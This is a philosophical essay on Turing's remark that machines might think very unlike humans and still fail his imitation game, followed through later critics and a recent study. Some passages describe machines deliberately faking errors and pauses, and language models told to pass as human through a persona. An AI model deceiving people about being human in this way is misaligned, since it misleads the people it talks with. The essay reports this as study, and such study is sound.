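# Turing's concession that machines might think in ways very unlike a man

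## What Turing wrote and where it stands in his paper

Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who set out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, broke German codes during the Second World War and afterwards joined the University of Manchester. In October 1950 the philosophy journal *Mind* published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, his paper on whether computers could think (Turing, 1950). In it he proposed what people now call the Turing test, in which an interrogator holds typed conversations with a hidden machine and a hidden human. The machine does well if the interrogator often mistakes it for the human.

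On the third page of the paper, Turing discussed an objection to this proposal in five sentences. The objection was that a machine might think, but so differently from a person that it could not pass for one. He called it "a very strong one" and in the same sentence gave a reason for not worrying about it.

### The imitation game

Turing opens the paper with the question "Can machines think?" and drops it within a paragraph. Answering it would require definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions had to follow ordinary usage, he writes, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he considers absurd. He replaces the question with one about a party game, which he names the imitation game. Later in the paper he calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion".

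A man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C) of either sex play the imitation game. The interrogator sits in a separate room, knows the other two only as X and Y, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. Questions and answers go by teleprinter so that voices don't reveal who is who. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly and may lie. When asked about his hair in Turing's example, he says the longest strands are about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can say the same. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing replaces his original question, "Can machines think?", with whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

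Turing describes the game loosely. In his first statement of it the machine seems to face a woman, and eight pages later it faces a man. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges complains in *The Turing Test, 1950*, part of The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook, that the man-and-woman version only confuses matters, since a man who wins it has not shown that he is a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replies that this version sets the pass mark, because the machine has to fool interrogators as often as the man did. Copeland also thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted the machine to impersonate a woman specifically. The dispute matters little for the passage about different kinds of thinking, where "a man" reads most naturally as "a human being".

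Turing liked the game mainly because it separates physical from intellectual capacities. He did not want to penalise a machine for failing to shine in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A typed conversation hides these physical differences, but the objection is about differences in how the two players think, which can still show in what they type.

### The five sentences on page 435

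In the first sentence, Turing allows that someone might criticise the game because the odds are "weighted too heavily against the machine". In the second, he says that a man pretending to be the machine would make "a very poor showing". In the third, he explains that the man's "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic" would give him away at once.

Turing leaves the reader to draw the inference. Nobody would conclude that a man cannot think because he fails to pass for a machine, so it is hard to see why failing to pass for a man should count against a machine. Turing goes straight on to ask more generally whether machines might do something "very different from what a man does" that still "ought to be described as thinking".

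With the word "ought," Turing asks what would deserve to be called thinking, whatever people in 1950 were willing to call it, but he gives no standard for deciding. He had just refused to let common usage settle what thinking is, and he predicted that usage would change enough by the end of the century for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

In the fifth sentence, Turing grants that the objection is very strong, but replies that "at least", if somebody builds a machine that plays the game satisfactorily, "we need not be troubled by this objection". This reply depends on a machine that did not exist in 1950. The words "at least" suggest that Turing knew he was offering less than a full answer. He does not deny that there could be thinking of a very different kind, and he does not say that his game would detect it.

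In the next paragraph of the paper, Turing considers a related worry, that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man. He doubts that this makes much difference and says he will assume that the best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give. Because the rules reward human-sounding answers and Turing assumes the machine will give them, a machine that thinks in its own way has no chance to show it.

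### A sum with a mistake in it

A page earlier, among his specimen questions, Turing has the interrogator ask a witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

The error is in the hundreds column, where 9 plus 7, plus 1 carried from the tens, makes 17, so the digit should be 7. Someone who forgets the carried 1 gets 16, writes 6 and arrives at the figure Turing printed. People make this kind of error on paper. Turing does not comment on it or say whether the witness is the human or the machine, so a reader could take the figure for a misprint.

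A passage on page 448 makes a misprint unlikely. There Turing considers the claim that an interrogator could unmask the machine with a few arithmetic problems, because of its "deadly accuracy". He answers that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes" chosen to confuse the interrogator. The pause would be part of the same disguise. Turing reckoned that the parts of a 1950 computer that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells do, and such a machine did not need half a minute for one addition. A machine that is good at sums therefore has to hide that ability to pass. This is a small example of the objector's complaint, because the game gives the machine no credit for the way it really does the sum and a good deal of credit for concealing it.

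Turing saw another way for the machine to get sums wrong. Near the end of the paper, he proposes building a simple "child machine" and teaching it. He remarks that a machine which had learnt its part would probably make mistakes without special coaching, since learnt processes never give complete certainty. Such a machine would have less to fake because its arithmetic had become more like a person's, but the objector is asking about machines whose thinking stays different.

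### Its place outside the nine objections

Turing raises the objection that machines might think very differently from a man in section 2, "Critique of the New Problem", where he asks whether his new question is a good replacement for the old one. The objection is not among the nine he lists and answers later in the paper, which are what readers who know the paper at second hand tend to know. That list makes up most of section 6, "Contrary Views on the Main Question", which fills nearly half the article. It begins with the theological objection that thinking belongs to the immortal soul and ends with an argument from telepathy. The others include arguments from mathematical logic, from consciousness and from Ada Lovelace's remark that Babbage's planned computer could originate nothing.

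It makes sense that Turing put this objection in section 2, apart from the nine he answers later. According to most of those nine, machines cannot think, or cannot do some particular thing that people do. The argument from consciousness, which Turing took from a lecture by the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, implies that a machine might talk convincingly and still have no thoughts behind the words. The critic in section 2 instead grants that a machine might think, and objects that the game would fail to detect this.

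Turing's tone toward the nine numbered objections is also different. He is "not very impressed" with theological arguments, and he recommends consolation rather than refutation for people who simply dread the idea of thinking machines. He calls only one of the nine strong, the argument from telepathy, because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. "A very strong one" is therefore high praise in this paper, yet Turing answers the objection that machines might think very differently from a man in one sentence.

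Turing presents the famous question as a criticism that someone might make of the game, and he later calls it "this objection". Speaking for himself, he concedes that the objection is "very strong". Some evidence suggests that the critic's idea appealed to him. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) prints a letter that Turing wrote in about June 1951 to Beatrice Worsley, a computer pioneer. He tells her that nobody will ever make a man by programming a computer, and that the result will "just be another species of the thinking genus". He wrote this some months after the paper appeared, in a private letter about whether computers could reproduce the behaviour of nerve cells, so it cannot prove what he believed in 1950. But it makes it harder to read "very strong" as mere politeness.

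Much of this context is lost when the question is quoted alone. Quotewise, a quotation site, prints it under Turing's name with no source, no hint that a critic is speaking and no reply, so a reader will take it for Turing's own thesis. *Turing Quotes*, from the Turing Digital Archive of his papers at King's College, Cambridge, includes the sentences about the weighted odds and the man's poor arithmetic but ends just before the question.

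A third version comes from the 2014 film *The Imitation Game*. Vice's *Intelligent Design Inside the Imitation Game* reports that the character of Turing tells a policeman that of course machines can't think as people do, and then asks whether thinking differently means not thinking. Everyday Power's *25 Alan Turing Quotes From The Father of Modern Computing* lists that speech and credits it to the actor, Benedict Cumberbatch. The character's question is a fair paraphrase of the one Turing asked in 1950, but the claim that machines can't think as people do has no basis in the passage, where Turing asks only whether they might think very differently.

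### Manchester in 1949 and the BBC in 1952

Turing wrote the paper at Manchester, where engineers had built the world's first stored-program digital computer. He was in the middle of an argument with Jefferson, who held a chair at the same university. On 9 June 1949 Jefferson lectured to the Royal College of Surgeons in London, and the *British Medical Journal* printed the lecture that month as *The Mind of Mechanical Man*. Jefferson would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet or a concerto "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Two days after the lecture, Turing answered in *The Times* with a joke that already allowed machines a standard of their own. He said the comparison was perhaps a little unfair, because another machine would better appreciate a sonnet written by a machine.

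Turing and Jefferson met again on 27 October 1949, when Manchester's philosophers held a discussion on minds and computers. According to the surviving notes, *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, Turing described a machine that runs into a contradiction and goes back over the steps that led to it. Jefferson thought this counted against the machine and asked whether human beings do this kind of thing. Turing replied that mathematicians do, and somebody murmured a question about whether mathematicians are human beings. Jefferson was judging thinking by human habits, and Turing answered with an example of humans who do what the machine did.

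Gonçalves argues that this quarrel shaped the test. In 1948 Turing had described an imitation game built on chess. In the debates of 1949, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi dismissed chess because its rules can be fully specified, and Jefferson held that speech sets human intelligence apart from that of other animals. Gonçalves says Turing chose conversation in 1950 as a concession to both. If so, the game favours human-like performance at least partly because of Turing's opponents, and it is less surprising that he readily called the objection strong.

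Jefferson and Turing argued again on BBC radio, in a discussion with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite and the mathematician Max Newman. The BBC recorded it on 10 January 1952 and broadcast it on 14 and 23 January. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts, puts the audience at about 100,000. The text survives without any recording.

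In Turing, Braithwaite and colleagues (1952), *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Jefferson asks Turing whether he has a mechanical definition of thinking. "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," Turing answers. If pressed, he could say little more than that it was a sort of buzzing inside his head. He wants instead to separate the properties of a brain that are worth discussing from those that are not. As an extreme example of an irrelevant property, he says that the brain has the consistency of cold porridge, and that nobody should rule out a machine for being hard. He then describes the test again, now with a jury that questions one hidden witness at a time. He suggests calling the machines that pass "Grade A", to leave open whether they think. The machine may use tricks to seem more human, such as waiting before it answers or making spelling mistakes.

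Later in the programme, Turing comes close to the 1950 objection without mentioning it. Jefferson has been saying that machines have no emotions. Turing expects that a machine that had really learnt from a teacher would show something like temperamental scenes as a by-product. These would be "distinctly different from the corresponding human ones", though recognisable as variations on them. He adds that such a machine "would have to do quite a bit of acting" in one of his imitation tests. It might show a quite impressive resemblance to a man if compared "in a less strict sort of way", but he does not say how to make that comparison.

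## Why Turing thought the objection could be set aside

Turing grants that a machine might think and still lose the imitation game. He answers that this need not trouble anyone if some machine can play the game well. That looks like an answer to a different worry, since the objector was asking about machines that play badly. There are four cases to keep apart:

| | The machine passes | The machine fails |
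|---|---|---|
| **It thinks** | Correct result | A thinking machine goes unrecognised |
| **It does not think** | A machine gets credit for thought it lacks | Correct result |

The objection is that a machine might think and still fail the imitation game. Turing replies that some machine might pass, which doesn't address the machine that fails. He could still think this reply was enough because of the question he wanted the game to settle.

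### One success is enough

Turing wanted to know whether machines can think, and a single thinking machine would settle that. Suppose ten machines think, and nine of them fail because their conversation is too strange. If the tenth passes, the answer is still yes. His argument comes to this:

1. Any machine that plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks.
2. Some machine can play it satisfactorily.
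3. So some machine can think.

Turing's argument does not require every thinking machine to pass the imitation game. Even if the objector is right that many thinking machines would fail, the conclusion still stands if one would pass. In section 3 of his paper, Turing says he is asking whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", not whether all digital computers would, or whether the computers of 1950 would.

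Turing's reply answers the objection only if some machine eventually passes the test. If none does, the machines that failed might all think in unfamiliar ways. The reply also doesn't help someone decide whether a particular machine that has failed the test thinks.

Turing makes the same argument in section 3. There he admits only digital computers to the game, although he would have liked to allow every kind of engineering, and a critic could complain that other machines might think too. He answers that this restriction, "like our criterion for 'thinking'", will be unsatisfactory only if digital computers are "unable to give a good showing in the game". In both places he sets a narrow condition, admits that it may exclude something, and says that one success under it would be enough.

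Turing expected machines to succeed at the imitation game. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. In 1952 he was more cautious and thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine could pass an unrestricted test (Proudfoot 2024, *The Turing Test*).

Turing's "only" is too strong, though. A good showing by digital computers would be weak evidence of thought if machines that don't think could also give one. The argument therefore depends on step 1, which Turing doesn't defend until later in the paper, in his answer to the argument from consciousness. In *Turing Test*, a survey of the debate's first fifty years, Saygin, Cicekli and Akman (2000) summarise his defence as a choice between accepting tests of this kind and accepting solipsism, the view that nobody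 can know that anyone else thinks. Turing saw no reason to apply that view to machines when people don't apply it to each other.

### A sufficient condition or a definition

Jack Copeland uses the passage to work out what kind of claim Turing was making. A computer could do something that ought to be called thinking and still fail the game because it stood out in conversation, so Copeland argues that thinking can't be defined as success in the game. He says success is "arguably" a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one. Similarly, someone who breathes spontaneously is alive, but someone who doesn't may be alive too.

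Several well-known readers have taken Turing to be offering a definition of intelligence. Copeland quotes the philosopher Ned Block, who wrote of Turing's influential "behaviorist definition of intelligence", and Andrew Hodges, who called it an operational definition. The cognitive scientist Robert French (2000), in *The Turing Test*, also describes the test as "a simple operational definition of intelligence". An operational definition identifies a property with the result of a measuring procedure. If intelligence were passing the test, it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that had failed was intelligent anyway, as Block (1981) points out in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Turing raises the possibility of such a machine and calls it a strong objection, so the passage is good evidence against reading him this way.

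The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), agrees that Turing meant the test only as a sufficient condition for intelligence. He adds that Turing, who had designed an early chess program, must have believed that a program could act intelligently without being able to talk.

Block's position is harder to rebut than Copeland's quotation suggests. In the 1981 paper Block says that Turing "was willing to settle for a 'sufficient condition' formulation", and he cites the five sentences in full in a footnote as evidence. Both men think the passage gives up the claim that every thinking machine must pass, but they differ over how strong the remaining claim is. Block treats it as a claim about the concept of intelligence, which one imaginable counterexample would refute, while Copeland treats it as a claim about the real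 world. The passage doesn't settle which reading is right, since Turing doesn't discuss there imaginary machines that pass without thinking.

The philosopher James Moor argued in 1976, as Saygin and colleagues report, that passing Turing's test is good evidence of thought, though later evidence can overturn it. He defended the test again in 2001 as an inductive test, and gave the example of discovering that a machine had passed only because a hidden person was running it by remote control. He thought a pass was strong evidence because an interrogator can probe, in depth, almost any activity that people associate with thinking. Finding out how a machine works might change the verdict, but he saw no need to wait for that before reaching one.

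Moor also allowed that other behaviour by a computer could show that it thinks, so there might be other evidence of thinking in a machine that fails the test because it converses strangely. The philosopher Douglas Stalker objected in 1978 that a computer's program, physical structure and surroundings explain its behaviour better than thoughts do. Moor replied that explanations at different levels need not compete, just as an account of a machine's circuits doesn't compete with an account of its program.

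### How much a pass and a failure would tell us

To illustrate how lopsided the evidence can be, suppose that half of all candidate machines think. Suppose also that thinking machines pass 10% of the time, because most of them are too unlike people to sound human, and that unthinking machines pass 0.1% of the time.

Now take 2,000 machines, of which 1,000 think. Of the thinking machines 100 pass, and of the others one passes. That makes 101 passes, 100 of them by thinking machines, so a pass raises the probability of thinking from 50% to 99%. The other 1,899 machines fail, and 900 of those think. A failure lowers the probability only to about 47%. In the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

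- After a pass: (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99
- After a failure: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) ≈ 0.47

These figures already account for the objector's point, since they assume that only 10% of thinking machines pass. Turing can accept the point and still learn a great deal from a pass, but he can't learn much from a failure. If 90% of thinking machines passed instead, a failure would lower the probability that the machine thinks to about 9%, and people would have good reason to take failures seriously.

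Turing's concession weakens the test if thinking machines pass very rarely. Suppose half the machines tested can think, and 0.1% of the unthinking ones pass. If only 1% of the thinking machines pass, a machine that passes has about a 91% chance of being able to think. If thinking machines pass as rarely as unthinking ones, a pass is no evidence of thought. A higher rate of false passes weakens the evidence more. If 5% of unthinking machines and 10% of thinking machines pass, the chance that a machine that passes can think is only 67%.

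The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* argues that playing the game many times, in long sessions against skilled interrogators, can make a lucky pass as unlikely as we like. But repetition doesn't help a machine that thinks in an alien way, because it will probably fail each time for the same reason.

### Strange conversation and strange machinery

The words "very different from what a man does" could describe a machine that converses as no person would, or one that converses just like a person but works quite differently inside. An interrogator will notice the strange conversation but has no way to detect a difference in the internal workings.

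An intelligent machine could easily give itself away. Block imagines one with a "machinish" style that a good judge would spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which an interrogator could expose by asking whether it is a machine. Instead of deciding which player is the machine, judges could decide whether each player is as intelligent as an average person. Block thinks this change fails because, as a definition, it would circularly explain intelligence by judgements of intelligence, and because prejudiced judges might still mark the machine down for its style.

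Turing did not mind if a machine worked in an unfamiliar way. He wanted to allow for a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked because they had developed it largely by experiment. If such a machine talked as people do, it would pass, and the objector could not complain that the game was weighted against it. Objections would then come from people who think the game is too easy on machines.

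In *Mind* in 1964, the philosopher Keith Gunderson objected that "part of what things do is how they do it". Saygin and colleagues describe his parody of the imitation game, in which an interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to tell a man from a woman by how each steps on it. The man is then replaced with a box that drops a rock on the foot when an electric eye detects it. The box might do as well as the man, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate. Gunderson also recalled John Henry, the railwayman of American legend who raced a steam drill. The drill outlasted him, which showed that a tunnel can be dug without muscles, not that the drill had muscles.

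Gunderson's steam drill can also support Turing, because it dug without muscles. Whether a machine can think by unfamiliar means depends on whether "thinking" is a word like "digging", for getting a certain kind of thing done, or more like "having muscles", where the means matter. Gunderson assumes that it is like "having muscles", but his example doesn't show this.

Block takes a position in between. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and publish with us as equals. Psychologists then discover that the Martians' minds process information quite differently from ours. Block writes that denying them intelligence on that ground would be "crude human chauvinism". But he thinks some kinds of machinery do rule out intelligence, such as the lookup-table machine now often called Blockhead.

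In 1956, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy published the idea of a machine that answers by looking up stored replies. In Block's version, programmers consider every conversation that people could type in an hour, a vast but finite number, and store those in which one party's replies are sensible. They might base these replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one and prints the next line. After the interrogator answers, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and prints the fourth. McDermott points out that the machine must also store timings, since Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Such a machine would pass Turing's test, but Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

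This is the reverse of the machine in Turing's passage, which thinks but fails the test. It threatens his reply more directly, because it is a counterexample to step 1. Copeland answers that Turing was making a claim about the actual world, where nobody could store such a table or search it in time. He finds a hint of this answer in the 1952 broadcast, where Max Newman remarked that the Manchester computer could find the best move in chess by analysing every possible game, but that this would take thousands of millions of years. Turing replied that the question of time would involve "all the real technical difficulty".

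Block's rough estimate was 10^1500 stored conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that he needed only a logically possible machine, because he was attacking an account of what intelligence is. That is a fair reply to someone who offers such an account, but it doesn't apply to Turing if Copeland is right. Block also suggested that a smaller machine might be possible in practice, with a vocabulary of 850 words and a few conversational tricks to save memory. McDermott doubts the intuition that the table is stupid. He argues that someone might produce it automatically from a working computer model of a human mind, and that anyone who credits the model with mental states should then credit the table with them too.

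Copeland's answer works against the full table, which nobody can build, but it doesn't show that every machine people can build will need to think in order to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that excluding a giant table does not exclude other ways of merely simulating intelligence. In the invented figures, the giant table adds nothing to the 0.1% of unthinking machines that pass, but some simpler trick might. Turing's reply depends on there being few such tricks, which he could not have known in 1950.

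### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

All of this assumes that whether a machine thinks is separate from whether anyone notices. Diane Proudfoot believes that Turing did not separate the two so sharply. Her evidence is "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of a report he wrote in 1948 for the National Physical Laboratory, which she quotes at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. Turing writes there that how far we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He adds that one man might consider an object intelligent while another, who had found out the rules of its behaviour, would not.

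Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, concludes that Turing took intelligence to be response-dependent, as some philosophers take colour to be. In the standard form of such a theory, a thing is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal observers in normal conditions. This would dispose of the objection completely, because a machine that never appeared intelligent to normal observers would not be intelligent. But Turing would then have had no reason to call the objection strong.

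Proudfoot avoids this result by keeping only the "if" half of the formula. On her version, a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in the actual world and in an unrestricted game. Nothing follows about a computer that does not appear intelligent, and Proudfoot cites the 1950 passage as her reason for leaving out the other half.

That fits what Turing wrote, but it leaves open what could make an unrecognised machine intelligent. In the earlier article Proudfoot argues against Moor that, if intelligence is an emotional concept, there is no observer-independent fact about it that a test could provide evidence for. On this view, a machine that fails the game might still think, provided that suitable observers would find it intelligent in some other setting, perhaps after studying its mathematics. If no observer would ever find it intelligent, it is hard to see what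 its intelligence could consist in. Turing could then accept that a machine might think and still fail his game, but not that it might think even if no observer would ever find it intelligent. The critic in his paper may have had both possibilities in mind.

Other scholars read the 1948 remark differently. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against prejudice in judging machines, and Gonçalves thinks he was referring to hostile reactions to thinking machines. Proudfoot objects that the game depends on the interrogator imagining intelligence in the machine, so Turing can hardly have regarded that response as a mere error. Shlomo Danziger holds that what counted for Turing was whether society would come to see machines as intelligent. Proudfoot replies that Turing called it absurd to settle the matter by a Gallup poll.

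Her conclusion doesn't follow from Turing's wording either. He writes about how far we "regard" something as intelligent, which could describe the people judging rather than what intelligence is. Two years later he asked what "ought" to be described as thinking, which makes more sense if people can be wrong about what counts as thinking.

Turing observes in his 1948 report that we have little temptation to imagine intelligence in something if "there seems to be little underlying plan". A machine that thought very differently from a man could easily give that impression and be misjudged, because a human interrogator might not recognise its plan.

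## Whether the test recognises only human-like thinking

A test that relies on human interrogators may favour machines whose thinking those interrogators find familiar. It would then be treating human thinking as the standard for all thinking, a fault philosophers call anthropocentrism or chauvinism. Turing raised this worry himself in 1950, but some of the critics who later pressed it hardest never mention that he did.

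P. H. Millar took up this question in *Mind* in 1973. As Saygin and colleagues report, he complained that the game measures only human intelligence, because it makes people treat a machine as though it had human aims and a human cultural background. He thought a Martian or a machine should be able to show intelligence by behaviour "well-adapted for achieving its own specific aims".

To use Millar's standard, judges would have to know what a machine's aims are, which may be hard if the machine is very unlike a person. The standard is also too broad. A thermostat's behaviour is well adapted to keeping a room warm, but few people would call a thermostat intelligent. Millar would have to add what makes well-adapted behaviour intelligent, and Turing had devised his game to avoid that kind of definition.

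### The seagull test

*Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990), published in the same journal, made the point with a parable. On a large Nordic island, the only flying animals anyone knows are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flying. It can't just be moving through the air, because a pebble thrown out to sea does that. Clouds and balloons stay aloft without flying, and penguins have wings and feathers but stay on the ground.

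After reading Turing, the philosophers give up on defining flight and devise a Seagull Test. They watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other tracking a machine whose inventor says it can fly. They may run any experiment but may look only at the screens. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine flies.

The islanders draw no conclusion when a machine fails their test, since it might still be able to fly. The test rightly excludes bullets and soap bubbles, but it would also exclude helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds. French suspects that only seagulls would pass, and perhaps only seagulls from that island.

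Robert French accepts Turing's claim that any machine able to pass the test would necessarily be intelligent, but rejects his claim that people would before long be able to build one. French thinks only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass, so passing guarantees "culturally-oriented human intelligence" and the test is nearly useless for studying intelligence in general. He does not rule out a machine with such experience in principle, but it would have to fall off bicycles, smell sewage and taste strawberries, and he assumes that no computer will do so in the foreseeable future.

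If French was right, no machine would pass the test for a very long time. That would weaken Turing's answer to this objection, which depends on some machine eventually passing. French does not discuss the passage in which Turing raised the objection.

### A name for a teddy bear

French's case rests on what he calls subcognitive questions, whose answers reveal unconscious associations that people build up by living a human life. One example is to rate the made-up word "Flugly", from 0 to 10, as a name a child might give a teddy bear. French thinks it would be hopeless as a glamorous film star's surname but suits the bear, because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and because even "ugly" recalls the Ugly Duckling.

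Before the game, the interrogator puts 50 to 100 such questions to a sample of people and averages their answers. She then asks both players the same questions and picks the one whose answers are closer to the averages as the human. A machine cannot look up "Flugly", and its programmers cannot prepare for every word someone might invent.

French argues that it would be impossible to ban these questions as unfair, because nobody could separate them from ordinary ones. "Rate dry leaves as hiding places", for example, contains only everyday words, but a sensible answer depends on knowing that children hide in piles of autumn leaves. Questions about analogies and categories, which any test of general intelligence would need, draw on the same store of associations.

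He also imagines a being exactly like us except that its eyes are on its knees. It would have a very different experience of riding a bicycle, wearing long trousers and walking down a crowded corridor, and enough questions would reveal that it isn't human. Nobody thinks the position of the eyes has anything essential to do with intelligence. This is a better example for the objector than a Martian, because a tiny difference is enough to make an intelligent being fail the test.

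According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, French's questions would probably not work as reliably as he supposes. Few interrogators would think of asking them, and people may not agree on the answers. One of the entry's authors considers "Flugly" a bad name for a teddy bear because it sounds like "fugly", a slang word at his old college. The entry also suggests that a machine that learned language by training might pick up the same associations as a child.

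### A poor target for research

Other critics were concerned more with how the test affected AI research than with what a pass would prove. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that it led people in their field to disown the field's successes. Expert systems, programs that advise on one specialised subject, had done well commercially. People still called them "brittle" because they worked only on the subject they were designed for, though few would criticise another kind of machine for that. Manufacturers were using AI techniques in cameras, photocopiers and cars, but often nobody called the results AI.

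Hayes and Ford predicted that a machine combining such techniques would be "lightning-fast and superhumanly accomplished in some ways, curiously inept in others", and would not pass the test. Engineers could hide its inhuman talents, as Turing had proposed to hide the machine's accuracy at sums, but Hayes and Ford compared this to gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They noted that one program in the Loebner competition, an annual contest between conversation programs, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human speed. Some judges in the competition had also mistaken a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs of information.

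The strongest part of their case is the history of flight. For centuries inventors copied birds, which was reasonable when nobody knew which features mattered. Progress came when the Wright brothers stopped copying and worked separately on lift, power and control. Experiments with artificial flyers then revealed the principle of the aerofoil, which people could now recognise in a gull's wing. If intelligence is similar, machines that think in unfamiliar ways might teach us more about human thinking than imitations of people would.

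The Stanford Encyclopedia calls the charge that the test is chauvinistic "completely beside the point", because Turing never made passing it a necessary condition for thinking. The entry adds that, with good enough translators, any two intelligent beings might manage some kind of conversation. A translator would help less if the machine's remarks still seemed strange in English.

Turing's concession is a good reply to anyone who thinks that failing the test shows a lack of intelligence. It is a weaker reply to French, whose islanders say outright that failure proves nothing. He objects instead that a test only human-like thinkers can pass has little use.

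The reply does not answer Hayes and Ford's argument about research. Passing the Seagull Test may be enough to show that a machine can fly, but an engineer who wants to carry 200 passengers across an ocean has no reason to aim at passing it. The encyclopedia largely concedes this in a later section, agreeing that making artificial people should not be AI's one central ambition. It defends the Turing test as one long-term goal among others and says there is little evidence that serious thinkers ever thought it defined the field. Hayes and Ford had given some evidence, quoting a 1993 textbook by Matt Ginsberg that defines AI as the enterprise of building a system that can reliably pass the test.

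### Counting words that begin with "Flu"

French predicted that the test would expose a machine without human experience. Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, agreed that the test is too narrow and that "a truly alien intellect" would fail it. But Turney thought a computer with no body could answer French's questions using what people had written.

He used AltaVista, a search engine that covered about 350 million web pages. To rate "Flugly" as a teddy bear's name, he counted the pages containing both "bear" and "teddy". He then counted how many of those also had a word beginning with "Flu" within ten words of "bear". The proportion estimates how likely such a word is to turn up in that setting:

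- Teddy bear: 421 / 508,833 ≈ 0.00083
- Accountant in a film: 4 / 21,682 ≈ 0.00018
- Glamorous actress: 1 / 12,216 ≈ 0.00008

Turney converted these proportions to a scale from 1 for the lowest to 10 for the highest. The teddy bear got 10, the accountant 2 and the actress 1, which is the order French had given. With the same approach, coconut shells rated above radios as musical instruments, and radios above banana peels. Turney reports that French seemed to find the answers human-like.

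The scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Turney's scale always gives one item a 1 and another a 10, however close together they are. The only page about an actress concerned a milk advertisement and matched because it contained the word "Fluid". When he rated smells, a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor each got 5, his default score, only because no page matched either search. Turney wrote the searches himself, and although he allowed himself one attempt at each question, he admits that his unconscious associations may have guided him. He checked the answers only with an informal survey.

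Even so, he had found a gap in French's argument. French assumed that living a human life was virtually the only way to acquire human associations, but a machine can also learn them from what people write about their lives.

### GPT-4.5 against human witnesses

Large language models, AI systems that learn to predict and produce language from very large amounts of text, take this much further. For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They first released their results in 2025.

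Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and had eight messages. The baselines were GPT-4o, which is an older language model, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

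Jones and Bergen told all the language models that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. In some games, they also told GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They later ran 15-minute games with 205 other Prolific participants, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The figures below show how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

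| Machine | 5-minute games | 15-minute games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Random guessing would give 50%, so interrogators found GPT-4.5 with the persona more convincing than the real people. Even the undergraduates, who could ask about campus life, judged it to be the human, over a fellow student, 69% of the time.

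GPT-4.5 passed without ever having tasted a strawberry, which counts heavily against French. French had also said that any reasonable set of questions would include subcognitive ones. Interrogators in half the games asked about things like opinions, emotions, humour and experiences, and questions about human experience were among the least effective at identifying the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest this is because the models' training text contains a great deal about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

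French's defenders can reply that nobody in the experiment played his rating game, which uses 50 to 100 questions and average ratings from other people. That game might still expose a language model. But if they say that only such a game counts, they are defending a much narrower claim than the one French made about ordinary questions.

The result also makes it hard to hold both of his main views. If passing the test guarantees intelligence, then GPT-4.5 is intelligent without having lived a human life. Anyone who denies that it is intelligent has to say either that these games were too easy or that passing doesn't guarantee intelligence.

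The most telling comparison for Turing's objection is between GPT-4.5 with and without the persona. The model was the same in both conditions, and so was whatever ability it had to think. Its success rate doubled with the persona because it had instructions on how to seem like a particular sort of person. At the bottom of the table, GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, which some interrogators judged to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

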